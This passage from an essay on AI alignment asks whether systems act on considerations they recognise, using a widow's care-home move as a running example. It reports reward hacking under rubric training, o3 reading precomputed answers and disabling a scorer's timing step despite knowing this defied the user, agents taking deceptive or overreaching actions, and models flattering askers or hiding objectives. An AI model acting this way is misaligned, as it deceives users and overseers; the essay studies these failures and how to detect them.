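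Wang and Huang are right that a single number contains less information. Nobody could tell from a total of 1.34 which part of the work was weak, and a system might learn more slowly if it had to find out what raised its score by trial and error. They also say that such a score controls only one direction of improvement, but if that is the direction in which the true value increases, small changes in the other directions make the work neither better nor worse. Their proof requires some dimensions to have no effect on the score, which doesn't follow from K being smaller than N. The café owner's profit is also a single number, and it works as an incentive because it depends on nearly everything she does. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this solution fails when the employer can't observe the total value well enough.

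No real scorer will match true value exactly, but an imperfect one can still help a lot. Suppose an overall judge gives the way staff treat residents half the weight it deserves. At λ = 0.9, the system splits its effort about 77/23 and the total value is 1.36 instead of 1.09, which recovers about four fifths of the loss.

Whether the system acts on what it recognises depends heavily on whether the scorer responds to everything important, and roughly how strongly. The scorer's own ability to recognise these considerations therefore matters too. A model judge can mark down a condescending answer only if it detects the condescension, and a hurried human rater who prefers long answers will pass that preference on to the system.

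In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) turned Wang and Huang's idea into software for inspecting reward models. The developer supplies a list of quality dimensions and some test examples, and the software estimates which dimensions the examples fail to cover. This could reveal a gap in the testing of tact, for example, but only if the developer had included tact in the list. Nadaf also found that a standard way of estimating how much each component of a reward model contributes to its score didn't predict what happened when the software altered those components. The average rank correlations for the two reward models tested were −0.26 and −0.03, so looking inside a reward model is not yet a reliable way to find out what it responds to.

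A more capable system's work could be harder to score. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of ability a system gains more by making its work difficult to judge than by improving it. A 200-page comparison of care homes is harder to evaluate than a one-page recommendation, even if the system that wrote it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

### Rubrics and what they reward

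In fields without answer keys, much recent training uses rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that mixing rubrics for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones can work better than using either alone. People can read a rubric to see what it rewards, which they can't do with an overall score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested how well training on rubrics works. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a model judge decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers wanted to distinguish failures caused by a judge misapplying a good rubric from failures caused by a rubric leaving out something important.

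To catch misapplied criteria, three leading models from different companies marked the same answers as the training judge. The comparison focused on criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, all three leading models rejected 39% of this new credit early in the medical training and 65% by the end. Typically the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or had given credit for something the answer merely implied. With a stronger judge, the share of rejected credit stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't grow.

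Even with the stronger judge, the rubric was still a problem. The three leading models compared the medical model's answers with those of the original, untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.1 points less relevant and 2.9 points less concise.

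Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened partly because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything it should avoid. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or free of something undesirable. Rubrics for care advice would have the same problem, because nobody can list every way of talking down to an old woman.

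The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited. They did only one training run in each condition, the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline in quality is a correlation, and the leading models may share blind spots with the judges they were checking. The model they trained was also small and rather old. Still, the leading models gave opposite verdicts on the same answers depending on whether they had the rubric. They could apparently detect losses in quality that the rubric didn't cover, which supports the idea that an overall judgement can respond to things a list leaves out.

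A developer couldn't solve this simply by training on the overall judgement instead, because that judgement will have biases of its own and training is very effective at producing answers that exploit them. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a model is trained hard against a fixed reward model, the score can keep rising while true quality declines. An overall judge that seems reliable on ordinary answers may be much less reliable on the answers it scores highest.

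Rubric training can also produce unpleasant habits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness, and notes that these are harder to detect than explicit rule-breaking in coding tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model that learns to begin every answer with a neat bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the summary contains. The paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a template that suits a fixed list.

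None of this shows that the models recognised their behaviour as undesirable. A model that pads its answers may recognise that people dislike padding and do it anyway, or it may not recognise this at all. Distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment that tests the model's judgement as well as its behaviour.

### Training a model on its own judgement

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small open models write several short stories from the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more often than not, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. So the models could recognise better writing than they usually produced. Incentives don't explain this gap, which also appears in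 the many people who can tell that a speech is dull but can't write a good one.

The researchers then used this ability to recognise good writing to train the smaller model. A frozen copy of the original model compared new stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and stories that won more comparisons earned more reward. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half of the total weight, with the earlier criteria sharing the rest. With an ordinary fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. With the changing criteria, they kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's work to the original's 70.5% of the time.

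The improvement came largely from standards the model could already apply, since neither human ratings nor a stronger model supplied the reward. This is encouraging evidence that training can bring a system's behaviour closer to the standards it recognises. If a model can tell which of two letters to the widow is condescending, a developer could use those judgements to train it to write better letters. But the method relied on a written list of criteria, and beating a small model's first attempts at fiction is a fairly low standard.

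Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to check how far such training has progressed. They had their model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. If training is working, the gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric should shrink, because the model will do unprompted what it previously did only when told the criteria. The gap kept shrinking under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped shrinking partway through training, even though the reward continued to rise.

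### Models that know what the user wanted

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains clearer cases of a model acting against its understanding of what the user wanted. One task required o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time.

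Instructions made little difference. On another task, METR added requests to the prompt, such as not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs for each request. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

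In Wang and Huang's terms, o3 behaved as though λ was close to 1, but not on all tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs in one large collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often in another. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function in the second collection, though those tasks may also have been harder. λ therefore looks more like something that varies with the situation than a fixed trait of a model.

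The evidence that o3 understood is imperfect. On some tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it may not have recognised the problem there. METR also considers that the model may have treated the tasks as a game in which finding loopholes was allowed. And an answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model thought about the user's wishes before it acted. That doubt is smaller because OpenAI shared some of o3's private reasoning with METR, and the reasoning about cheating in it resembled what the model had written openly.

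More recent systems still have this problem. METR's June progress report (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have done so. METR wasn't aware of any agents outside artificial scenarios taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents joined a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

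These systems disregarded fairly obvious distinctions, such as the difference between writing a fast program and copying the answer. Something as subtle as the widow's dread could have even less chance of influencing an agent trying to meet a cost target that it can see. But a conversation with a worried family usually has no visible score, and resembles the part of training in which developers reward models for being considerate. METR similarly thinks its own tests are probably closer to the settings where models learn to maximise scores than to those where they learn to follow users' wishes.

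Developers could have another model watch for cheating and penalise it, which would discourage systems from ignoring what the user wanted, but METR warns that this may teach them to cheat less visibly. METR prefers that developers repair the scoring function each time they find a loophole. This works for software bugs but is harder to apply to tact.

### Whether seeing a reason moves anyone

Some philosophers would say that a system that ignores the widow's dread can't have recognised it as a reason. According to internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Michael Smith defended a version of this view by pointing out that motivation normally follows a change of mind. If a friend persuades you that you were planning to vote for the wrong party, you will usually come to want to vote for the other one, without needing any reward.

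Externalists think that a person can make the judgement and feel no motivation. They cite the amoralist, who knows that stealing is wrong and doesn't care. Michael Stocker described people in despair or exhaustion who can see what would help their friends but have no desire to do it. R. M. Hare replied about the amoralist that such people use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean only what others call wrong. Smith handles despair by limiting his claim to practically rational people, roughly those whose desires aren't distorted in such ways.

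Even if internalism is true, it does little to protect the widow. Suppose a system detects her dread, explains it well and recommends the building anyway. An internalist who followed Hare would conclude that the system knew people treat dread as a reason but never judged it to be one. The theory would survive, but the widow would still be in the wrong home. Internalism also implies only that judging something to be a reason brings some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. In the example with λ = 0.9, the way staff treat residents has a positive weight but gets only 1% of the effort.

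Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the view most at odds with the idea that intelligence brings goodness. It holds that intelligence and final goals, which are the things an agent values for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" (quoted in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, 2020). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects this to Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions, and infers that good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter. The MIRI researchers in the dispute over the genie relied on much the same idea. Bostrom pointed out that the thesis doesn't require Hume to be right, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have a stronger opposing desire.

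How much the orthogonality thesis implies depends on what "can freely vary" means. The strong reading is that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in any given environment, while the weak reading is only that each combination is possible in some environment. The weak reading is easy to believe, but it implies little about the systems companies build, because their training is one particular kind of environment. A brilliant system that cares only about paperclips may be possible but unlikely to result from training on human writing and ratings.

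Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021) describes and replies to their objection in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI could escape human control. Müller and Cannon think the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They say the claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether one's goals are worth pursuing. A system with that ability might notice that its cost target was a poor reason to send the widow to a building she dreads.

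Häggström answers that the whole argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A system that never questions its goals could still outmanoeuvre people, just as the care-home system could find the cheapest bed in the city without considering whether price was what mattered. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise holds that the ability to choose effective means doesn't amount to having any particular ends. Instrumental intelligence could even include a detailed understanding of the dread, as it did for the salesman with a room to sell.

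Häggström's reply seems right about danger, but it leaves open what a system that did reflect on its goals would conclude. The system would need some standard for criticising them. One that cared even slightly about what the family wanted might give the cost target less weight after reflection, while one that cared only about the target might decide that its understanding of the widow was useful mainly for persuading her to move. Moral realists who think that clear reflection leads any rational being towards the right goals would be more hopeful, but relying on their view when choosing how to train a system would be risky.

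Heylighen uses biology to argue against the orthogonality thesis. He calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic, because in living things the two evolved together and serve the same drive to survive and flourish. What an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect that any evolved intelligence will have values, but they needn't be kind ones. A stoat, for example, knows a lot about rabbits because it hunts them.

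Language models learn from human writing about what matters to people, which gives developers something to build on that a purely instrumental system would lack. Whether a model keeps acting on what it has learned depends on what later training rewards. If the scoring leaves out a widow's dread, for example, training could lead the model to disregard it, even if the model could still explain the dread when asked.

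## Whether it could see what people miss, and how anyone could tell

The widow knows about her own dread, so the family can ask her whether a system has identified it correctly. A system more capable than people might also raise considerations that nobody involved has noticed. Suppose the widow, her children and the staff have all discussed the move, and none of them has thought about Joan, the breakfast friend, who would eat alone once the widow left. Most people would accept that this was an ordinary oversight as soon as somebody mentioned it. A system might also make the bolder claim that gathering frail old people into institutions wrongs them, and that later generations will think of care homes the way people now think of workhouses. The family would have to judge whether that claim was an insight or nonsense.

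### What counts as missing something

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. On this view, Joan's loneliness counted against the move before anyone thought of it, and the family missed it much as a doctor might miss a fracture. Ideal-observer theorists think a consideration matters if people would give it weight after better reflection, with all the facts and no personal stake. Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes, such as concern or disapproval, rather than report facts. An expressivist can still say that the family missed something, meaning that the family's attitudes fell short of standards it already holds, such as not making plans at a bystander's expense.

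These views agree about Joan but differ about care homes. A realist must accept that the system could be right about care homes even if no human would ever agree. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, considers an extreme version of this. According to the essay, followers of Kant expect rational beings to want the same things as they learn more. If so, superintelligent minds might converge on some purpose to which people are irrelevant.

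On the ideal-observer view, the system can't be right about something that people would reject after ideal reflection, so it has to work out where that reflection would lead. But a widow who knew everything about the building might no longer dread it, and it would be odd to conclude that her actual dread doesn't matter. Peter Railton answers this by asking what the fully informed person would want for her actual, less informed self. The informed widow would presumably want the frightened one to stay out of the building. Connie Rosati objected that nobody could take in all the lives she might lead from a single point of view, because living some of them would change how she saw the others. A superhuman system could simulate more of those lives than a person could imagine, but it might be unclear whether the result was still the widow.

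Expressivism seems to leave the system the least room to see what people miss. Simon Blackburn suggested that when I wonder whether one of my values is mistaken, I am wondering whether some improvement in my outlook, such as more information or sympathy, would lead me to give it up. Andy Egan pointed out in 2007 that, on this view, a value of mine that would survive every such improvement can't be mistaken, though I can still say that other people's deepest values are. A system could therefore show me that I fall short of my own standards, but not that I have made an error none of them would ever reveal.

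So the further a view allows a system to see beyond people, the less able people are to check what it sees. This may matter less in practice, because a system would do much the same work on any of the three views. It would find facts that people lacked, look for inconsistencies in their judgements, and work out how things seem to those who aren't consulted. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham argued that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and compared how people treated them with how people treated slaves. A realist can call this a discovery, and an expressivist can say that Bentham held his readers to a standard they already applied elsewhere. A superhuman system should be good at arguments like this. But consistency alone doesn't determine which judgement to change, since a reader could also become consistent by caring less about slaves.

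### Asking the system to extrapolate

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on its ability to recognise what people miss. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. If nearly everyone's wishes converged on sparing widows needless fear but were divided about care homes, the AI would act to prevent that fear but would not intervene in care homes.

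In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. People specify a procedure for working out what is valuable and leave the AI to carry it out. He argues that past generations held moral beliefs that now look terrible, that people today probably hold mistaken ones too, and that a superintelligence would be better placed to find the mistakes. Besides extrapolated volition, he considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, which suits a moral realist. Because people might not like the result, he also considers a milder version, in which the AI chooses the morally permissible action that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer.

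These proposals face the earlier difficulties too. Extrapolation requires separating people's values from their mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be done from a record of behaviour alone. People also couldn't check the answer against their current opinions, because extrapolation is meant to go beyond them. If the AI said that extrapolated humanity wants care homes closed, that could mean the procedure had worked or that it had failed.

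### Forecasting what people will come to value

It might be possible to test a modest version of extrapolation. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, proposes treating part of the problem as forecasting, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong. He used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. An OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, saw survey figures up to 2010 and predicted those for 2024. Some of the results were:

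| Attitude | 2010 | Predicted for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the ban on school prayer | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| Would legalise marijuana | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Supports abortion for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Thinks most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |

The model's average error over 16 questions was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming that nothing would change. That is useful but not remarkable. The model mostly underestimated how far attitudes would move. Its training text ran to September 2021, so it probably included a good deal about the period being forecast, a problem Ghenis acknowledges.

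In a cleaner test, he asked GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, to predict answers that the survey collected in 2024. Acceptance of same-sex relationships had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69%, with a 90% confidence range of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was about 55%, so repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error.

Ghenis thinks the fall may be temporary, and notes that the survey had moved largely online, which can change how people answer sensitive questions. He argues that the long liberal trend matters more for alignment than a three-year dip. He would like to forecast what people would value if they had more time to reflect and less material scarcity, and suggests that income offers a clue. In 2024, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relationships, compared with 43% of the poorest. But rich people differ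 from poor people in many ways besides having had more opportunity to reflect, as Ghenis partly concedes. Deciding which changes are progress and which are noise also takes moral judgement, and a forecaster could easily call a trend robust because they approved of it.

A forecast of this kind doesn't identify the consideration people are missing either. Someone in 1970 could have predicted growing acceptance of gay people from the ages of those who already accepted them, without understanding what everyone else was missing. Ghenis himself says that a forecast should inform democratic debate and doesn't settle what is right.

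### Models that have read only old text

A better test would require the model to name the consideration that people missed. Researchers could take a model trained only on text from before a certain date, describe a practice that people of the time accepted but later generations condemned, and ask what the practice's defenders were overlooking. They could then compare its answer with the considerations that later generations raised. If the two matched, the model would have done something close to recognising what people of the time had missed.

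The developer has to do this by leaving later text out of training. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. Schneider's test for consciousness requires a similar exclusion, but a harder one, because it is harder to find out whether a book describes an inner life than when it was written.

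Several such models now exist. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They want to know whether such models can arrive at inventions and discoveries made after the training cutoff, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model about half that size on text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions a family called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models in a family like that could help show when a consideration first became available to them.

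Later text still gets into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a collection of Chinese texts from before 1424 whose compiler found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of the documents. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses from their texts, but don't claim to have removed everything.

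Modern ideas can also leak in when the model is taught to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and an earlier version of Talkie spoke in lists after this training. A modern judge might also reward modern moral opinions, which would ruin the test. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building answers only from words in old documents, plus common words such as "the", although a current model wrote some of the questions.

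Nobody seems to have published a moral version of the test. The closest thing is a study by Yakura and colleagues on whether talking to Talkie would change people's picture of the past. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences for Talkie and GPT-5.5 to complete. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was that it is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Its answer on hitting a misbehaving child was that it is justifiable.

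This shows that a model can inherit the blind spots of its training text, but the study didn't test foresight. The researchers asked each model for a verdict and preferred the position it took most often. They didn't ask what supporters of that position might be missing. Many writers had attacked laws against interracial marriage by 1930, and Talkie may well have been able to state their arguments.

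This also complicates the proposed test. Plutarch objected to cruelty to animals some 1,700 years before Bentham, and most later moral insights have similar predecessors. A model that raised such an objection would have picked out a neglected minority view rather than invented a new one. That would still be very useful, because people who miss a consideration have often ignored someone who tried to point it out.

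The test must also count false alarms. In 1913 many educated people considered eugenics a humane and scientific cause. A model that recommended both eugenics and votes for women would be good at recognising what reformers of the time supported, but would have poor moral judgement. Testers would therefore need to list causes that later generations rejected as well as those they accepted. *ProgressGym* (2024), a collection of dated historical texts for research on alignment and moral progress, could supply material for both. A realist would add that later acceptance is only evidence of being right, since people in 2026 presumably have blind spots too.

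Present models are probably too weak for a failure to mean much. On difficult multiple-choice questions from school science exams, where guessing would get about 25%, Luo and colleagues' model scored 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while a small modern model scored 51.6%.

### Why nobody can simply mark the answer

Nobody can yet use hindsight to judge an answer about care homes in 2026. A rubric doesn't help, because it gives no points for a consideration its writers missed, however important. For the same reason, Zhu and Lazar's scoring couldn't show whether the considerations that only the models listed were any good.

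A model used as a judge would already need the ability being tested. Kilov and colleagues compare this to having students mark each other's homework. Their own method needs no judge, but it can only show that a model's list stays stable when irrelevant details change. Human raters may have missed the same things as everyone else, and some no longer do the rating themselves. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which AI was involved in up to 45% of survey submissions.

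Checking a system's answers against one another doesn't solve the problem either, because it could give the same wrong answer about care homes every time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes consistency, which is whether a model's moral verdict stays the same when the order of the options is reversed, from validity, which includes whether the verdict stays the same despite the slant of the person asking. According to the title, training models on moral arguments that the models themselves had rewarded made them "decisive but pliable".

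### Knowledge that a system doesn't report

In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a general form of this problem. A developer can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may need a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check that picture directly. Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learns something checkable would naturally report it too. People can check whether the widow goes quiet in the car, but whether she would be happy in the new home may be inaccessible.

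Asking the model may not reveal what it has recognised. Suppose the developer trains it to answer questions, rewarding correct answers where people can check and plausible answers where they can't. The model can do well by reporting what it internally represents. But if it predicts its trainers accurately, it can score at least as highly by giving whichever answer would please them most. This second strategy may need less new machinery, since the model already has to be good at predicting people. Training could then produce a system that correctly predicts the widow will be miserable but gives the family the answer they find most believable.

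There are already mild signs of this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A care-home system might likewise tell a thrifty son that his mother is adaptable and an anxious daughter that she is fragile.

Christiano saw some reasons for hope. An honest answer should take less computation, because the strategic model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say about it. But he didn't see how to exploit this.

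In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu restated the problem as eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer. Their example was a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted footage will still appear to show the diamond. The system's internal model may represent the theft, but a question-answering component trained on human judgements could learn to give the answer that a person watching the screen would believe.

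Researchers have since tried to read such knowledge from inside models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for probabilities p(yes) and p(no) that minimised

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term penalises the probe for assigning 50% to every statement. The method needs no labels marking which statements are true, so it could in principle find knowledge that people lack. On average it was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

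But many things besides truth behave this way. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of an invented character to each passage, and the probe often learned to detect the character's opinion instead. A probe meant to detect what matters to the widow could similarly detect what her son thinks matters.

Alex Mallen and colleagues had better results. They trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on prompts without Bob. When Bob appeared, the probes still recovered most of the correct answers, including on questions harder than those used to train them. This suggests that probes might recover knowledge that a model withholds. But the researchers already knew the correct answers to their questions, which covered subjects such as arithmetic, and nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about the ethics of care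 homes.

### Whether people come to agree

A more direct approach is to let the system explain itself and see whether people come to endorse what it says. This works well for Joan, because the family would immediately recognise her as a reason. It particularly suits the ideal-observer view, on which agreement after reflection makes something a consideration.

But people can come to agree for bad reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and some were world champions. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking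 to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mainly by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. The number of claims was a better predictor of a group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. People barely noticed when claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up. A family convinced by a 15-minute chat that care homes are the new workhouses may therefore have been persuaded by a good argument or just by the number of claims.

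One remedy is to make the system say less. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A system should usually be able to state a good consideration briefly, as in "Joan would have nobody to eat with". Brevity only reduces the problem, though, because the slower AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater.

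Another way to tell is to have somebody argue the other side. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. A good opponent can expose a bad argument, at least when one side can quote evidence. A dispute about care homes offers less to quote, and two copies of the same model may share blind spots, so the opponent should sometimes be a different model or a person.

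It also helps to check whether agreement lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so most of what looked like endorsement had gone. Fading doesn't prove that an argument was bad, because people forget good ones too. It would be more informative to see whether family members bring up the consideration themselves a year later, when an aunt has to move. Researchers could also have the same system argue for some considerations they believe in and some they have invented, and compare how many of each people still accept later. If the invented ones last just as well, lasting agreement is weak evidence that a consideration is sound.

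### Planting something to find

Testers can create an answer key from considerations that only they know about. They might interview the widow privately, learn about the dread, and give the system a file in which the only trace of it is her silence in the car. They could also use old cases in which the important consideration came out later. Neither the system nor the people grading its general quality would know what to look for.

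The testers should compare these files with otherwise identical ones that lack the clue. Suppose the system raises the planted consideration in 80% of files that contain the clue and in 10% of those that don't. It is then eight times as likely to raise the consideration when the clue is present. If the family had thought there was a one in five chance that a place like this frightened her, their odds were 1 to 4. A warning from this system should raise those odds to 2 to 1, or a chance of about 67%.

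This seems the most practical of the four approaches, because it needs neither a theory of ethics nor access to the system's internals. It also exposes a system that warns about everything, because its warnings would be equally common in both kinds of file. But somebody has to know the answer to plant it, so the method tests whether a system sees what a particular family has missed. Success at that is only indirect evidence that the system would see what everybody has missed. A system with an excellent record on hidden fears might still judge unreliably whether care homes are unjust.

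### Predicting regret

The system could also turn its claim that Joan matters into a prediction that, a year after the move, the family will wish they had thought of her. Anyone could check that, at least roughly, and over hundreds of families the system would build up a track record.

There is some evidence that models can make predictions of this sort. According to a commentary from QUT, an Australian university, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found a strong correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the results of 70 social science experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The commentary warns that predicting people's responses doesn't amount to understanding them. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative group of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another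 person's choice did.

Agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can do it by always picking the popular option. If 70% of people prefer one life, such a model agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). To be useful here, a model would have to predict the regrets of this particular family.

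Regret is also an imperfect measure. A family might not regret a bad decision, because people come to accept their choices. Bad luck can also cause regret after a good decision, for example if the widow happens to catch pneumonia. A family that has heard the prediction may feel regret because they were told to expect it. Testers can avoid this by sealing the prediction until the year is over, but then it comes too late to help that family. Nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out, but testers could randomly decide which families receive the system's advice and compare the two groups' averages.

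Most importantly, regret comes too slowly for blind spots that a whole society shares. Many slave owners died without regretting anything.

### Looking inside the system

The remaining approach is to inspect the system's internal representations. If suppressing one that tracks Joan's loneliness changes the recommendation, her loneliness probably influenced the advice.

Basic moral content is easy to detect inside a language model. According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), an earlier paper in the same series showed that probes could tell moral text from neutral text using even the earliest layer of the open model OLMo-2. That layer has done very little to combine words into meanings, so the probes were probably responding largely to vocabulary. The newer paper looks for separate representations of different moral frameworks, which is closer to what the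 family would need but still far from detecting something as specific as a particular friend at breakfast.

A probe of this kind also needs labelled examples. Researchers can label passages that involve loneliness because they already have the concept, but they can't label examples of a consideration that nobody has thought of. Other methods sort a model's internal activity into recurring patterns without labels, and researchers then guess what each pattern represents by reading the passages that produce it. A pattern that appears in passages about care homes, workhouses and orphanages might represent a wrong that people have overlooked, or it might represent large buildings with shared dining rooms.

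Inspection may be better at catching dishonesty. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. The objective was planted, so this test has the same limitation as one that uses a planted consideration, but it suggests that inspecting a model can sometimes reveal things that talking to it doesn't.

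If such methods improve, they could show that a system which condemns care homes really does represent them as wrong and isn't telling the family what they want to hear. The family would still have to decide whether the system was right, but they wouldn't have to wonder whether its stated view was its real one.
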